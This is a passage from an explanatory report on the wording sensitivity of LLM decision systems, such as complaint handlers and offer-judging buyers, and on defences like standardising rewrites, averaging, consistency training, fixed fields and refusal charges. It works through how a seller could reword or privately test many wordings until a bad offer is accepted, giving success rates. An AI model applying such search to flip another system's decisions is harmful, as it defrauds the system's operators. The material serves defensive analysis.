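The plain style reduced the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87%, but it did not detectably make individual decisions more consistent. The 95% interval for the fall from 0.147 to 0.138 includes zero. Averaging decisions over three styles reduced the average difference by 18%, partly because an average of three decisions always varies less than a single decision. A majority vote over the three styles lowered disagreement on payment by only half a percentage point, and the interval for that change also includes zero.

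Priest's explanation is that a standardising rewrite is itself a new paraphrase. The texts support this. Of the experiment's 55,800 rewrites, 55,001 were distinct, whereas most would have been duplicates if GPT-4o-mini had turned all 36 versions of a complaint into the same plain text. The original style still explained 32% of the variation in vocabulary among versions of the same complaint, down from 72% before rewriting. A seller who changes the submitted text therefore still changes the text the model judges, though less directly.

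The same rewrites instead reversed a slight bias in Jev. Before standardisation, it favoured older and better-educated styles; afterwards, it favoured younger and less educated ones by about as much. Standardising style can therefore create a new consistent bias.

Standardising a complaint requires one extra model call, about as large as the call that makes the decision. It kept 99% of GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity to relevant facts, but at least one of two auditing models flagged a material change to the facts in 6.5% of the standardised texts. The rewrites were also less emotional, so they may hide distress that a bank should notice. Priest advises keeping the original complaint for the record and for human review.

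### Averaging over private rewordings

A buyer could instead reword each offer several times in private and average the model's scores. Suppose an offer has an average margin of −2 and the wording noise is logistic with scale 1, so the model accepts it under 11.9% of single wordings. Averaging nine independent rewordings leaves the average margin at −2 but cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a third, from 1.81 to 0.60. The model then accepts only if the noise exceeds 3.3 standard deviations. The probability of this is about 0.05% on a normal curve, or about 0.07% after accounting for the logistic curve's heavier tails.

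A majority vote over the nine decisions would accept about 0.2% of the time, because a vote doesn't take into account the size of each margin. Averaging also helps good offers, since an offer with a margin of +2 would almost never be rejected. It doesn't help an offer with a margin of zero, which still has an even chance of being accepted.

These figures require independent noise, but all nine rewordings start from the seller's text. If the seller's emphasis or order of facts survives the rewriting, it moves all nine margins together. Let ρ be the share of the noise variance that rewordings of one text have in common. Averaging n of them multiplies the variance by

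ρ + (1 − ρ)/n,

which never falls below ρ.

Jev's scores in Priest's experiment allow a rough estimate of ρ. The average difference between two versions of a complaint was 0.085 with one standard style and 0.068 with the average of three, a ratio of 0.80. If average differences are proportional to standard deviations, using three styles reduced the variance to 0.64 of its value with one. Setting ρ + (1 − ρ)/3 equal to 0.64 gives a ρ of about 0.46. The estimate assumes the three styles are equally noisy, and it counts any facts that the first rewriting changed as shared noise.

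With that ρ, nine rewordings are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more would barely help. The offer at −2 would then have about a 6% chance of success on each try instead of 0.05%, and a seller with ten tries would succeed about half the time.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of averaging in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. Models that read both images and text watched recorded robot movements and scored progress towards a written goal from 1 to 5. Rewording the goal made a model give between 3% and 61% of recordings both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5), depending on the model and the kind of rewording. The researchers then generated five new variants of each wording and averaged the scores. This reduced contradictions and errors in all five models they tried, but a noticeable number of contradictions remained.

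Averaging can fail almost completely when answers share the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 answers from small models to rough estimation problems were typically equivalent to only 1.08 independent answers. Those errors came from the problems rather than their wording, so the figure illustrates how shared errors limit averaging but does not estimate the effect for offers.

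Private rewordings also prevent a seller with a copy of the buyer's model from testing the exact texts that the model will judge. But if the buyer generates new rewordings at every submission, resubmitting an unchanged offer gives the seller a new draw, so the buyer should generate them once for each offer and reuse them.

### Training for consistency

A model trained to treat equivalent texts alike would need no extra calls. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, studied training on several wordings of each task. A *gradient* gives the direction and size of the change that training makes to each model parameter. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each wording and found that, for 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

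Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES removes these conflicts. It sets the smallest 20% of each wording's gradients to zero, finds the direction with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the gradients in that direction. Prompt-DARE drops a random 20% instead of the smallest. The table gives the variance of a model's score across wordings of the same question, for questions it could answer in at least one wording. A question that a model gets right in exactly half its wordings has a variance of 0.25. The tests used 11 datasets whose tasks and wordings did not appear in training.

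| Model | Ordinary training on many wordings | Prompt-TIES | Prompt-DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.114 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.033 |

The variance roughly halved in the two small models, including on unseen wordings, but Llama3.2-1B's average score fell from 52.2 to 50.0 with Prompt-TIES and to 48.1 with Prompt-DARE. The larger models gained little or nothing. Sadrieh attributes this to their training with LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that adjusts a small set of added parameters.

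The gain almost vanished when Sadrieh scored the models by which of the listed answers they ranked highest. With Prompt-TIES, the variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 in Llama3.2-1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 in Qwen3-0.6B. Ranking is closer to choosing between "accept" and "decline", so the halving may not carry over to purchase decisions. Sadrieh argues that ranking hides sensitivity that appears when a model writes its own answer. Sadrieh also read the answers to six questions by hand. The models always wrote one of the two listed options, and Prompt-TIES gave the same answer for every wording of four of the questions. The choices themselves had become steadier on these questions, although Sadrieh picked the six on which the comparison model varied most.

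Sadrieh also tested a method that penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between wordings. In the two Llama models, it produced the most consistent probabilities of any method on the training tasks and wordings, but that advantage disappeared on new ones. This failure matters here because an adversary can use wordings the buyer never trained on.

A similar penalty worked better on a narrower task. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The flip rate on 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and the average shift in margin between wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. On a second collection of X-rays, the shift fell by 68%, but the flip rate fell only from 13.6% to 7.8%. This may be because training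 also shrank the margins, so smaller shifts could still flip answers.

In one test, a model trained for consistency alone learned to answer "Yes" to everything. Training it on the correct answers as well prevented this, but a buyer using a model to judge offers may have no agreed correct answer for a borderline offer. If the buyer trained only for consistency, the model could end up accepting every offer or rejecting every offer.

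Jeung and colleagues added a penalty on the variance of scores when they trained Qwen3-VL-4B. The share of recordings with contradictory scores fell from 7.6% to 4.2% for synonyms, and from 20.0% to 5.7% for rewrites that described the goal instead of the action. Much of this improvement may come from learning the task, since RoboReward-4B, which was trained to score robot progress, had rates of 3.4% and 8.6% in the same tests.

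In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that their answer stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average standard deviation of accuracy across three wordings fell by about a quarter on general-knowledge questions. But the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, and Mistral-7B became less consistent on mathematics.

Models with specialised training still change a few answers when a question is paraphrased. *SecJev* (2026) describes decision models trained for computer security tasks. Paraphrasing a question lowered their accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed 1.6 to 4.6% of their answers.

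### Rules outside the model

A buyer can also restrict what the seller submits or how the system turns the model's scores into a decision. The table compares four such rules for a bad offer with a margin of −2 and a good one with a margin of +2. The figures assume independent logistic noise with scale 1. In the third column, the seller tests a hundred wordings on an exact copy of the buyer's system and submits one that the copy accepts.

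| Rule | Bad offer, up to ten submissions | Bad offer, a hundred private tests | Good offer, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| Fixed fields | 12% | 12% | 88% |
| Memory of refusals | 12% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| Limit of three tries | 32% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| Minimum margin of 3 | 6.5% | 49% | 27% |

**Fixed fields.** The buyer's form might ask only for the item, quantity, price, delivery time and warranty. The original, reworded and reformatted versions of the office-chair offer would then all produce the same record, so the seller would get only one draw. The bad offer would still have a 12% chance of being accepted, because the form's own wording and layout may happen to favor it. Structured data made Jev far more responsive to one sales claim than ordinary text did, so the buyer should test the form before relying on it.

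The seller can still change the terms slightly, for example by offering the chairs at 119.99 dollars and then at 119.98. Each price is a new input, and the change costs the seller almost nothing. If prices were rounded to the nearest dollar, the seller would have to make larger changes to get a new input. If a model fills in the fields from free text, the values it enters may depend on wording, but the buyer can check a few numbers more easily than a rewritten paragraph.

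The main drawback of fixed fields is that they leave out information. A supplier willing to take back unused chairs has nowhere to say so, and the buyer may refuse an offer that is better than it looks. A box for other terms would solve that problem but let the supplier vary the wording again. Fixed fields have not yet been tested directly. Priest's experiment is the nearest test, but its standardised complaints were still free text.

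**Memory of refusals.** The buyer records the facts of each offer it refuses and gives the same answer when those facts come back in other words. This works best when the facts are stored in fixed fields. If a model decides whether two texts describe the same offer, the seller can search for a wording that the model fails to match. Memory also makes mistaken refusals permanent, because the 12% of good offers that fail on their first submission stay refused. The buyer could reopen a case when the terms improve by a set amount, such as a 2% lower price. This method has been argued for but not tested, and a seller could avoid it by returning under another company's name.

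A limit on how many wordings a seller can try has to be tight to help much. Jeung and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this, because they varied the number of wordings per recording. With Qwen3-VL-235B, they found contradictory scores for 13.8% of recordings with three wordings, 20.0% with five and 21.2% with fifteen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 12.5%, 21.2% and 29.0%. A limit of five tries would therefore leave a seller most of the available reversals. But a tight limit also gives a seller whose good offer fails by chance fewer opportunities to correct the mistake.

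A charge discourages repeated tries without forbidding them. If a sale is worth 100 dollars to the seller, a fee on every submission must exceed 11.92 dollars to deter the offer at a margin of −2, and honest sellers pay it too. Charging only for refusals is fairer to them. The charge must then exceed 13.53 dollars, but a seller with a good offer at +2 would pay only about 1.61 dollars on average for a first submission. Deterring offers nearer the boundary takes a much higher refusal charge, about 61 dollars at −0.5. No published study has tested either kind of charge against reworded offers, and sellers can avoid most of the expense by testing their wording privately.

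**With a minimum margin**, the buyer accepts only if the score for "accept" leads by at least a set amount. This lowers the chance of accepting a bad offer on each try, but it only shifts the boundary, and the score still varies randomly with the wording. With a minimum of 3, an offer at −2 behaves like one at −5 under the ordinary rule, and a good offer at +2 behaves like one at −1, so the buyer refuses 73% of good offers in the table.

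Priest's results indirectly test whether a stricter payment rule makes decisions less dependent on wording. Under Jev's threshold rule, 8.6% of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites received payment, and two versions of the same complaint received different decisions 3.3% of the time. Under a generally stricter rule, which allowed payment only when it was Jev's most probable remedy, those figures fell to 6.6% and 2.5%. Disagreement fell almost exactly in proportion to payments, so the remaining payments were no less dependent on wording. Fewer strong claims were also paid under the stricter rule. The difference in payment rates between complaints with a documented bank error and those where the customer was at fault fell from 77.0 to 72.5 percentage points.

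Some rewordings shift the margin too much for any practical minimum margin to guard against. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that MedGemma-4B answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a margin of 8.75 in favour of yes. When asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it answered with a margin of 0.625 in favour of no. They took this example from a set of known flips, so it doesn't show how often such large shifts occur.

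The buyer can refuse fewer good offers by sending any offer whose margin is positive but below the minimum to staff for review. In the example with a minimum of 3, staff would review 61% of the good offers at +2 and 11% of the bad ones at −2 on their first submission. That saves most of the good offers, but staff would still do much of the work that the model was supposed to take over.
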